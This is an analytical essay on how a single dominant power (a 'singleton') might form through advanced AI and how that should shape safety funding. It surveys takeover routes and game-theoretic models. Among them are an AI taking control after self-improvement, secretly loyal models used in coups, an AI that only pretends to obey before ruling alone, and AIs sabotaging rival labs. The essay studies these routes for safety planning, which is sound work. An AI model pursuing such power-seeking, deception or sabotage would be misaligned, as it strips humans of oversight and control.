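# Dividing AI safety effort between a single dominant power and a world of many: should the fastest route to a singleton set the priorities?

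## What a singleton is, and what has to be decided

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in remarks published in 2002. The term is now common in debates about advanced artificial intelligence because many participants expect, and some fear, that one AI system, or one group controlling such a system, will end up with power over everyone else. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful agents continue to coexist and none is in charge.

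The two futures seem to call for different preparation. If one agent runs the world, almost everything depends on what that agent values. If many agents share power, each one's values matter less, and the arrangements that stop them from fighting each other or displacing humans matter more. People who fund or do AI safety research must divide limited money and time between preparing for each future. One proposal is to find the fastest route to a singleton and base the priorities on that route.

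### What counts as a singleton

Later writers mostly build on the definition in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that a philosophy journal published in 2006. Under this definition, the agency at the top has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power is more demanding. A government that taxed the whole planet but might fall to a coup would have only the second. The United Nations, whose role is mostly advisory, has neither.

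Whether something is a singleton also depends on the boundaries of its domain. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach of Earth. Many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

A singleton can take many forms within those limits. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) that nothing else could threaten or thwart. Another is a human mind that someone has uploaded (copied into a computer) and then enhanced until it is superintelligent and dominates the world. He also allows for a singleton that nobody sets up, which could arise if all sufficiently advanced cultures converge on the same values.

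The strangest case is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check who complies, outsiders begin to lose by not joining, so they join too, even if only for selfish reasons. If the code also prescribes enough to make the whole world act towards common goals, the code and its followers together are the "agency" at the top, even without a ruler or a capital city.

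A singleton doesn't have to be monolithic either. It could contain many agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. A machine singleton might guarantee security and little else, staying so far in the background that people hardly noticed it from day to day. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that a singleton might instead obliterate the civilisation it takes over. On Bostrom's account, all these forms can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every party would prefer to avoid.

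Some writers use the word more narrowly. The textbook answer in *What is an AI singleton?* covers only an AI that gains decisive and lasting power over all humans and all other AIs. Most people have this case in mind when they worry about a singleton, but it is one of several, and the choice of definition affects which route counts as fastest.

### From many agents to one

A multipolar outcome is a lasting state of the world with several powerful agents, none of which can impose its will on all the others. Today's world of rival states is multipolar, though it may not stay that way. Multipolar outcomes vary as widely as singletons do. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay on the two kinds of future, describes a range from an oligopoly of a few AIs, whose actions one would naturally predict with game theory, to a population of AIs so large that one would study it with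 economics or evolutionary biology.

A multipolar world, by definition, has several powerful agents, but humans need not be among them. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a comparison with chimpanzees, who have lost control of their future even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Many competing AI systems could take control of the future from humanity just as a single system could, so a multipolar future is not necessarily safe.

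A decisive strategic advantage could turn a world of many agents into a world of one. The phrase comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and means a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world if it chooses. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more exactly, requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. This is a high standard. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, observes that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get the result it wanted in any of them.

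The usual illustration is the short period after 1945 when only the United States had atomic bombs. Readers of Bostrom's book argued about it in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). One thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had been willing to keep bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Nobody can settle this now, but the example shows two things about such an advantage. It is an ability, which a country may have but decline to use. It also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

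The obvious first step for an agent that does use such an advantage is to make sure that nobody else acquires one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes such an agent stopping every other AI programme by threat or military action. If it can keep them stopped and keep control at home, it has become a singleton.

Most explanations of how anyone could get so far ahead involve takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Takeoff would be fast if AI systems matched a good human researcher in the spring and had far surpassed every human team by the summer, and slow if the same passage took fifteen years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who have modelled how many superintelligences to expect, use the term slightly differently. They end takeoff when an AI is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence,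 which could happen before it is superintelligent.

Most people expect recursive self-improvement to drive any fast takeoff, with AI systems improving AI systems and each gain helping to produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, and could build a better one, which could build a better one still. How much of a lead this creates depends on how long each round takes. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives three to six months as a common time for training a successor system. At that pace, a developer with a six-month lead would complete one or two rounds before its rivals began their own. If rounds took a few hours, it would complete hundreds.

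The last term is alignment, which means making an AI system act on the values or intentions of the people it serves. A system told to raise a company's profits that does so by reporting fake sales is misaligned with an owner who wanted real profits. A system can be aligned with anyone's values. One that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would be well aligned with the dictator, though everyone else might want it to fail.

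### The singleton hypothesis

In the same note, Bostrom also presents what he calls the singleton hypothesis, the prediction that intelligent life that originates on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He treats this as an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

His first reason is historical. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, it ends in a single unit. The second reason is technological. Better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, faster communication and AI could all make it easier for one agency to keep the world united. A breakthrough in AI, or in nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule, might also give one agency a big enough lead to stop the rest from catching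 up. Finally, people may come to want a singleton if only a singleton can remove some of the dangers they face. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

He also sees forces that work against a singleton. Cryptography lets people keep their communications and transactions private, so a singleton that relies on central control may become harder to form as more of life moves onto computer networks. If creating a singleton looked worse than doing without one, well-informed people might prevent it by resisting.

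The historical trend seems the weakest of these reasons, at least on its own. It rests on half a dozen examples, and the most recent are bodies that share power with nation states and have not absorbed them. The argument from a technological lead does not depend on the trend, and it is the one that took hold in discussions of AI. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* says that most of these discussions assumed until recently that a single system would end up in control.

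A more practical difficulty with using the hypothesis as a guide to action is the word "eventually". The hypothesis would come true if a democratic world federation formed in the year 3000, after a thousand years of many competing AIs. Someone could fully accept it and still think every decision of the next few decades should assume a multipolar world. A funder would need to know which kind of singleton could form, how soon, and whether anything done now would affect it.

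### The choice, and the claim about the fastest route

Benjamin Ross Hoffman set out the choice in an essay, *Paths to singleton*, whose first comments date from May 2016. If a singleton is coming, he argues, the AI that makes the decisions must have values under which humans continue to exist, and that may be the only problem that needs solving. If the outcome is multipolar, it may be more important to set up institutions that keep giving all the agents, including humans, a reason to cooperate. Learning how to detect the goals of a trained AI system is the first kind of work, and designing inspections that rival AI developers would accept is more or less the second.

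The choice matters only to the extent that one kind of work doesn't help with the other. Jessica Taylor, commenting on the essay, suspected that nearly all of the work carries over (this is called spillover). In her view, if you could make many superintelligent AIs cooperate with humans, you could combine them into a single system that acts for humans. If you could make one AI act faithfully for a person, you could give one to every group of people, and the AIs would cooperate on their owners' behalf. Hoffman found the first claim plausible but far from certain. He imagined a few large firms that each rent out weak AI assistants to the public. Any one firm could gain by merging its resources into a single powerful optimiser, but the assistants on the other firms' systems would be watching and would block it. This safeguard depends on having rivals, so it wouldn't work in a world with only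 one firm.

The claim about speed also comes from Hoffman's essay: "Of all feasible paths to a singleton, only the fastest one matters." Hoffman reasons that any established singleton would have the motive and the means to stop an equally powerful rival from emerging, so once one path produces a singleton, the slower paths no longer matter. This argument assumes that singletons are stable once they exist, which Hoffman takes to be always true, while Bostrom says only that it might be.

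As advice to a funder, the claim would be to work out which route would reach a singleton first and choose which safety work to pay for on that basis. If the fastest route were an AI that improves itself inside one laboratory, the funder would pay for work on aligning that AI and would not need to fund work on the slow growth of international government. Hoffman says only that understanding the fastest route is important for AI safety, and he leaves safety measures out of his framework.

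Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that even the original sentence was wrong, because a fast, feasible route may go unused or be blocked, and then the slower ones matter again. Hoffman accepted the correction and said he had meant the narrower claim that if one route is faster than another from the same starting resources, you can ignore the slower one until something impedes the faster one. This is much easier to defend but gives a funder much less guidance, because obstacles do arise. In his essay, Hoffman describes rivals who sabotage the leading project or tighten computer security to stop it, and notes that this may leave a slower, less detectable route as the fastest one remaining. The narrower claim also doesn't address how likely it is that any route will succeed.

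Cotton-Barratt also asked what counts as a singleton. He would have included "cooperative singletons", in which agents with different goals come to cooperate so thoroughly that the world acts as one. Hoffman conceded that the line between these and a peaceful multipolar world is blurry. In his example, most of the AIs in existence agree to share power and together design an oversight system that can take over any of them at will but does nothing except enforce the agreement. That system looks like a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though the people who helped to build it would have thought they were working on institutions for a world of many agents. Treaties and oversight bodies therefore belong on any list of routes to a singleton, even if they look slow compared with a laboratory's work.

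## Routes to a singleton and how fast each could be

The speed of a route depends on how soon it could begin and how long it would then take. It may not be possible to copy a human brain into a computer before the middle of the century, but an economy of such copies might then double in size every few weeks. Governments could open talks on a world federation tomorrow and still not have reached agreement in a hundred years. Assessing Hoffman's claim about the fastest path requires both figures, since a route that began in 2030 and took ten years would produce a singleton before one that began in 2060 and took a week.

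The chance that a route succeeds is a separate matter. A route that would take only a few months might still almost certainly fail.

### An AI that improves itself and takes control

This route begins once AI systems can do AI research well enough for recursive self-improvement. Later generations become far better than people at hacking, weapons design and planning, until one system, or many copies with the same goals, could defeat the people who run it. The system must also have goals that it could advance by taking control, either because alignment failed and nobody noticed in time or because its makers meant it to rule.

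In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, imagined the result as immense power guided by "the values of one to 10 minds". Nobody would have chosen those values, because nobody would have solved alignment.

Estimates of speed are mostly about how fast AI could do research, and less about how fast it could take over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. If that is right, an AI could design weapons that nobody else understands within a year or two of the start of the speed-up. It would still need to build them, or break into machines that other people had built.

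The research might also speed up much less than this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites evidence of diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay against building superintelligence, thinks the essay's whole case depends on a very fast takeoff. This route depends on one too, because in a slower takeoff developers have time to catch a failure and rival systems stay close enough in capability to resist.

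Outsiders might get very little warning that a singleton is forming. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up AI research, the internal models could become far more capable than the public ones in that time, without outsiders knowing.

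### A few people who use AI to take control

A person could use the same abilities to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary.

The simplest route is for leaders to replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. This might happen without a plot if an army in a hurry bought robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Another route is for a chief executive to order the AI systems that do his company's AI research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment.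 Finally, a handful of people might have sole use of the strongest systems. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a single project could run one to ten billion copies by 2030.

The plotters wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. They could command the army's robots, hack them or control them through a secret loyalty built into them. If the army had no robots, they could use AI to design and build a force of their own. AI could also help them seize power in older ways, by planning propaganda or finding gaps in a constitution.

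A coup in one country wouldn't by itself create a singleton, but Forethought argues that rapid AI progress might give the leading country extreme dominance over all others, so whoever seized that country could go on to control the world. A government could also seek such control openly, without a coup. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. One reason such an attempt might work is that a small lead in AI may compound into a much larger one (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026).

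Rivals would have strong reasons to interfere. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that they would consider stealing the files that contain a trained model, sabotaging the project or firing missiles at it. Theft may be the easiest. Kokotajlo reports that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese government has probably gained access already. A rival only slightly behind might also be strong enough to deny the leader a decisive advantage, even if the leader could easily defeat a country that still had today's AI.

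The coup itself might take days, though the preparation could take years. Spreading control from one country to the world would probably take years more, unless its lead were huge. The amount of warning would also vary. People would notice a president who demanded personally loyal robots, but secret loyalties might stay hidden until the day of the coup.

A state that set out to win the race might not rule afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* questions whether the winner could stay stable internally, since any group that controlled a superintelligence could ignore political checks. People who used AI to stage a coup might not keep power either. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post on Forethought's report, argues that such plotters would make an AI takeover much easier, because they would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people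 to keep those systems in check.

### A country that outgrows the rest

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay, starts from the difference between exponential and superexponential growth. If countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. Under superexponential growth, the rate itself keeps rising. This could happen once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. But most economists, according to the essay, don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

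In the essay's model, output after t years is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units, growing at 3.3% a year, and the rest of the world starts with 40, growing at 2.2%. After 15 years the leader has 120 units and the rest have 60. After 27 years they have 600 and 100, and about four months before year 30 the leader has 98% of the total. The formula gives the leader infinite output at year 30, so physical limits would have to break the pattern before then.

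The leader must start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter, which is a ratio of one to three with the rest of the world. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if the US ratio rose eightfold, to eight to three, the United States would have roughly 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

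Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. In one of the essay's examples, output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. If output later doubles every year, or even every week, the leader soon makes up the loss.

Copying is a harder problem for the leader. Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the last century. Forethought concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, and that its own companies would resist it because they would want to sell abroad. Someone replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong objects that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if a country were advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, its secrets wouldn't leak a hundred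 times faster.

This seems right about spies but less convincing about trade. In Forethought's example, American AI systems direct German workers in German factories to build new robots, which then build more robots in Germany. The technology spreads at the speed of the AI because the AI itself spreads it. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop selling its AI services, which brings back the problem of its own companies.

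To go from 60% to 99% of world output, the leader's output must double about six more times than everyone else's. If the leader's output doubled every year and the others' every two years, this would take about twelve years. With doubling times of four and eight weeks, it would take less than a year. Forethought thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, though not straight away.

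Other countries would see from trade and output figures that the leader was pulling away, and they might act before it became dominant. The essay sets aside military intervention, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that China might use force if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage. The leader's partners might also hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal traders can band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might still hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

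A leading power could use space to make its lead last, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth and no one owns the rest. In a 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed whether the United States, which might soon have about 99% of the world's launch capacity, could keep its rivals out of space.

A single company could try the same thing, but it would have to build an industrial base before competitors matched its AI. Forethought's example starts with a trillion dollars of factories and robots that double every month. After nine months they are worth $512 trillion, against about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. The essay first estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would make the company's attempt hopeless. A later note calls the faster growth more plausible if AI has already had a burst of software improvement.

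### Brain emulations that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered what might follow if whole brain emulations (uploaded brains) could do almost any job. He relied on a 2008 roadmap suggesting the technology might be feasible by mid-century.

Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. He thinks this willingness might multiply their output several times over, because the group could save an emulation's state when it was rested and focused, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards to make room for a fresh one. An emulation that cared about its own survival would rather escape, but one that regarded the next copy as itself might not mind being deleted. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards a similar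 view, that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere.

The group could also keep emulations loyal by deleting them. It could test a saved emulation exhaustively, run copies of it for a short time, and replace them with fresh copies before experience changed their values. That would give the group any number of workers, soldiers or police with identical motives.

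Competition would then favour such groups. If anyone could copy workers freely, wages would fall to the cost of running a copy, and a group with a modest advantage could outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them within months. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Because they could replace their losses with new copies, they might accept a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy even if retaliation would kill 90% of their own members, an outcome ordinary people would consider a catastrophe.

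The last step to a singleton could be peaceful. Two rival superorganisms could send joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides, to watch for breaches of a treaty. The teams could send only short, public messages and would regularly be reset to their saved states, so they couldn't pass secrets to their own side. Shulman argues that extending this arrangement to more groups could unite the world.

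The economist Robin Hanson rejected much of this in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Values are shared closely within organisms and firms but much less within species and nations, and he takes this as a sign that common values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that adapted to different jobs would be hard to merge again, and a group that kept restarting from one original would innovate less. He thinks property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains far more easily. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer pay for its computer time. He concludes that organisations would become somewhat larger at most.

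Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that markets alone would produce a world-sized superorganism. It is weaker against the inspection teams, which need only a limited number of reliable copies and could leave the rest of the economy varied. But in that case the singleton comes from a treaty, which the emulations help enforce.

It is also unclear how abrupt the change would be. *Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his suggestion that emulation might bring a slower takeoff, making a multipolar outcome more likely, and be followed by a second transition to AI. The group's organiser doubts that the takeoff would be slower. In any case, AI has advanced much faster than emulation since Shulman wrote, so emulation will probably start too late to be the first route.

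### Agreement and shared values

States could also create a singleton together out of a general wish for peace. Bostrom gives a more specific reason: a singleton formed in advance could stop one state or elite from gaining a decisive lead and using it against everyone else. It might also share the benefits more equally.

To form a singleton by treaty, states would have to accept inspection and give a common body enough force to overrule any of them. If the strongest member can safely leave, the treaty hasn't created a singleton. Getting the strongest states to submit is the difficult part. The strongest members of the United Nations have not given up their independence in eighty years.

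Advanced AI might shorten negotiations by making inspection easier and promises more believable, but it might also make the leading state less willing to bargain. Values could also converge without negotiation, but this has no timetable, and cultures with the same technology might not come to want the same things. Both routes would probably take decades or longer, mostly in public view.

### Routes that people choose as remedies

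Some people might pursue a singleton because they see it as the way out of a danger. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considered a world in which every AI project carries some risk of destroying humanity. If each project has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving fifty projects is about 36% (0.98^50), and the chance of surviving a hundred is about 13%. Making each project safer slows the decline, but the chance of survival keeps falling until something ends the period of risk.

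Dewey found four kinds of strategy that might end it:

- **International coordination**, in which governments jointly control or stop dangerous projects.
- **A sovereign AI**, which acts on its own authority to prevent dangerous projects.
- **An AI-empowered project**, in which people keep control and use AI to stop the others.
- **Some other decisive technological advantage**, which gives its holder the same power without relying on advanced AI.

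These strategies correspond closely to the routes above. A sovereign AI is a machine that takes control because its makers want it to, and an AI-empowered project deliberately does what a coup plotter or an ambitious state would do. A group with a large lead in brain emulation might be an example of the last strategy. Coordination is the exception, because governments could ban dangerous AI projects and remain independent in everything else.

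Dewey also says a strategy must still work if governments nationalise or restrict AI projects, and must cope with developers who can't or won't take safety precautions. Whoever uses a powerful AI to end the danger must first be able to control that AI.

People choose a strategy partly based on what they expect. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable when time is short and cooperation looks unlikely, though it is the riskiest of the options compared. Cooperative development works best with more time and an easier alignment problem. A worldwide moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard, but it is inherently the least viable option. A government that gives up on cooperation and starts to race makes cooperation harder for everyone else, so the likelihood of each route depends partly on what governments choose.

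### Speed, likelihood and the work each route needs

Nobody has measured how likely each route is to lead all the way to a singleton. The likelihoods below are rough judgements based on the arguments above.

| Route | Speed once it begins | Likelihood | Who holds power at the end | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Months to a few years | Disputed; depends on a fast takeoff | The AI | Little outside the laboratory |
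| A few people or a state using AI | Days for a coup; probably years for the world | Plausible in one country, much less so worldwide | A person, a company's leaders or a government | Little if loyalties are secret, more in an open race |
| Economic outgrowth | About a year to several decades | Low for one country, higher for a bloc | A government or an alliance | Probably years |
| Emulation superorganisms | Perhaps months, after a late start | Low, because AI will probably come first | Copies of a few people | Long before the first emulation, little afterwards |
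| Agreement or shared values | Decades or longer, perhaps less after a catastrophe | Low this century, higher in the long run | Common institutions, or everyone who shares the values | A great deal |

Emulation is the clearest case for rating speed and likelihood separately. It might be among the fastest routes once it began, but it is among the least likely to come first. Self-improving AI is a stronger candidate for producing a singleton soonest, but only if takeoff is fast, which is disputed.

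The routes also call for different safety work. If a machine takes control, what happens depends on its values, so the work is to give it good values and check that it has them. If people use AI to take control, or a state outgrows the rest, safety depends on whether anyone can hold them to account. Alignment doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a coup plotter needs an obedient AI.

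With emulations, much depends on whom people copy first. Shulman proposes shaping the early ones through careful selection, testing and cultivation, before competition shapes them. An emulation might be accurate enough to work but not accurate enough to keep the original person's values, as *Superintelligence 27* notes, and human values are not always kind. If a singleton forms by agreement, the problem becomes one of constitutional design, such as who commands the inspectors and how citizens can remove a bad government that has no rivals.

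One route can also lead to another. Forethought considers a coup one of the likelier reasons the United States would try to outgrow the rest of the world, because a small group with obedient AI could block the trade that spreads technology. If that AI were only pretending to obey, it could later remove the group and rule alone. Accountability might have prevented the coup, but once the coup had happened, the outcome would depend on the AI's values.

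## Estimating whether a lead becomes permanent control

Most of the faster routes to a singleton begin with one AI, company or country ahead of the rest. The leader then has to use its lead before the others can defend themselves or catch up. Estimating the chance of a singleton therefore requires comparing the length of the lead with the time the leader would need to make its control permanent.

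Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this comparison with their Lag-Attack-Defence model, in a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. They think a world with several superintelligent AIs would be safer than a world with one, but the model doesn't depend on that view.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AIs that seek power and act for themselves. The AI that begins takeoff first tries to disable the other, which might otherwise grow strong enough to interfere with its plans. The other tries to protect itself before that happens. An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence.

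Four lengths of time describe the situation:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI exists until it is at large and able to attack or defend.
- Lag time is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Count the days from the start of the first AI's takeoff. It can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second AI has to wait out the lag before it even starts, so its defence is ready after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. The first AI therefore wins if

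takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves

attack < lag + defence.

Suppose the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 3. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the defence is ready on day 28 and the attack on day 30. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, the defence is ready on day 1,018 and the attack on day 1,020. The second AI survives by two days in both cases.

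This is surprising, since most people who expect a singleton expect it because of a fast takeoff. The cancellation only works if both AIs' takeoffs last equally long, and they might not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that aligning a system may constrain it in ways that make it slightly less capable. If a careful leader needed five days longer than a careless rival, the lag between them would in effect be five days shorter.

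Bostrom thinks the shape of takeoff matters too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss his example of a project with a six-month lead. The project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. By then, its rival is six months past human-level AI, three months short of the crossover. Because progress speeds up late in the takeoff, the same six-month lead now separates systems with vastly different abilities.

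In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the speed and shape of takeoff make no difference, because only timing decides whether an attack succeeds. The two philosophers leave open whether that assumption is realistic. It may be nearly true of a break-in that needs only one unrepaired flaw in the rival's software. In a longer fight, the stronger side would surely have an advantage, so the speed and shape of takeoff would matter.

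### From lengths of time to a probability

Nobody knows how long any of these things will take, so the model needs probabilities as inputs. One method uses only the order of the three times that remain. If the lag alone is longer than the attack, the leader wins before its rival has finished takeoff. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins however small the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. This person might assign the following probabilities:

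| Order of the three times, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Sometimes |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Sometimes |

The probabilities of the four rows in which the leader always wins add up to 0.92. The leader can also win when the attack is the longest of the three. For example, a 10-day attack succeeds against a 6-day lag plus a 5-day defence, since 10 is less than 11. This person should therefore put the chance of a single winner between 0.92 and 1.

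The other method gives an exact figure but needs more detailed guesses. It treats each time as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain you are. The leader wins if the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time is above zero. This total is also normally distributed. Its average comes from combining the three averages in the same way, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations.

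Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out the two extreme cases in the table below. The middle case uses the same formula. All the times could be in days.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Almost 1 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 20 (SD 5) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.37 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

In the middle case the average is 15 + 3 − 20 = −2 days, and the standard deviation is √(9 + 25 + 1), or about 5.9 days. The leader falls two days short on average, but uncertainty about the attack time still gives it a fair chance. The result is very sensitive to the average attack time. The leader's chance would be 0.57 if the average were 17 days and 0.12 if it were 25. Two people who disagreed by a week about how long it takes to disable a superintelligent rival could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether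 the lead becomes permanent control, and neither has any way to measure that time.

Even the 0.92 isn't the probability of a singleton, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that at least one power-seeking AI of this kind exists. If you thought there was an even chance of that, 0.92 would become 0.46. The model also covers only conflict between AIs. An AI that had disabled its rivals would still have to deal with governments and armies, and they think ordinary models of war would suit that conflict better, since humans have no takeoff time or lag time. Disabling humanity would probably also take much longer than disabling a rival AI.

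### How long an attack or a defence might take

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think a defence will take longer than an attack, and they base this mostly on cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 hidden flaws and each side has time to find one, there is only a 1% chance they find the same one, so the attack almost always works. Even if the defender has repaired 90 of the flaws, an attacker who finds 20 at random will get in about nine times out of ten. The defender starts to win only after finding nearly every flaw, which takes a lot of work but may be possible for an AI that can search its own software exhaustively.

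After defenders find a flaw, they still have to get the repair onto the machines. According to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page of findings by a researcher at an organisation that tracks AI progress, an AI model called GLM 5.3 read security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, because the public fixes revealed where the flaws were. But an AI that defends its own computers might avoid this weakness, since it could install a repair at once without publishing it.

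Attack times would also vary with the method. Sabotage over a network might be quickest, since an AI that got into a rival laboratory's computers could delete the rival's model or secretly plant errors in its training. Killing or disabling the people who run rival projects, for example with an engineered disease, might take weeks or months to prepare. Gaining enough political influence to ban competitors would probably take years, because elections are years apart. Earning enough money to buy up all the computing power might also take years. With a lead of a few months, only the faster methods would be useful.

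### When the AIs can choose

The simple model rests on eight assumptions. There are only two AIs, and they know which of them began takeoff first. The leader can attack or do something else but can't defend, and the other AI can't attack. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can. An attack succeeds exactly when the target has no defence. There is only one round of action. Neither AI knows what the other has decided, and they can't make a deal.

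Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first drop the assumption that the leader attacks automatically. Instead it weighs how much it values three outcomes: winning (W), attacking and failing (F), and not attacking (N). If it thinks an attack would succeed with probability p, it attacks when

p × W + (1 − p) × F > N.

Rearranged, this gives p > (N − F) / (W − F). Suppose the leader values winning at 100, not attacking at 40 and failing at 20. It then attacks if it sees more than a 25% chance of success. If it values failing at 0 instead, it needs more than a 40% chance. A leader that accepted the 0.37 from the middle case would attack under the first set of values but not the second. Making failure modestly worse for the leader could therefore reduce the chance of a singleton from 0.37 to zero.

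A failed attack might leave the leading AI worse off, because the intended victim could retaliate or refuse to trade. If failing would leave the leader no worse off than holding back, any chance of success is worth taking. Holding back is also risky, because the rival might later overtake the leader and attack. The rival's decision is easier, because defending uses some of its resources, while going undefended could mean losing everything. It will therefore nearly always defend if there is any chance that the defence will be ready in time. Unless failure carries a heavy penalty, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack and their rivals to defend.

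Little changes if both AIs may attack or defend. The AI behind must finish its attack before the leader finishes a defence, so its attack time plus its lag must be less than the leader's defence time. In the middle case, the first two total 35 days and the defence takes 3. The AI behind also risks being disabled while it prepares. The leader gains little from defending instead of attacking, since even a failed attack would usually leave it about as well off as a successful defence.

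Uncertainty about who is ahead has a bigger effect. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of an AI that knows the gap is six months but thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind. In the middle case, an AI that is certain it leads has a 0.37 chance of success, but one that is 15 days behind has almost no chance. An AI that can't tell which position it is in should therefore put its chance at about 0.18. It also has to worry that someone else is about to attack, which makes defence more attractive. Laboratories that keep their progress secret may create this doubt unintentionally.

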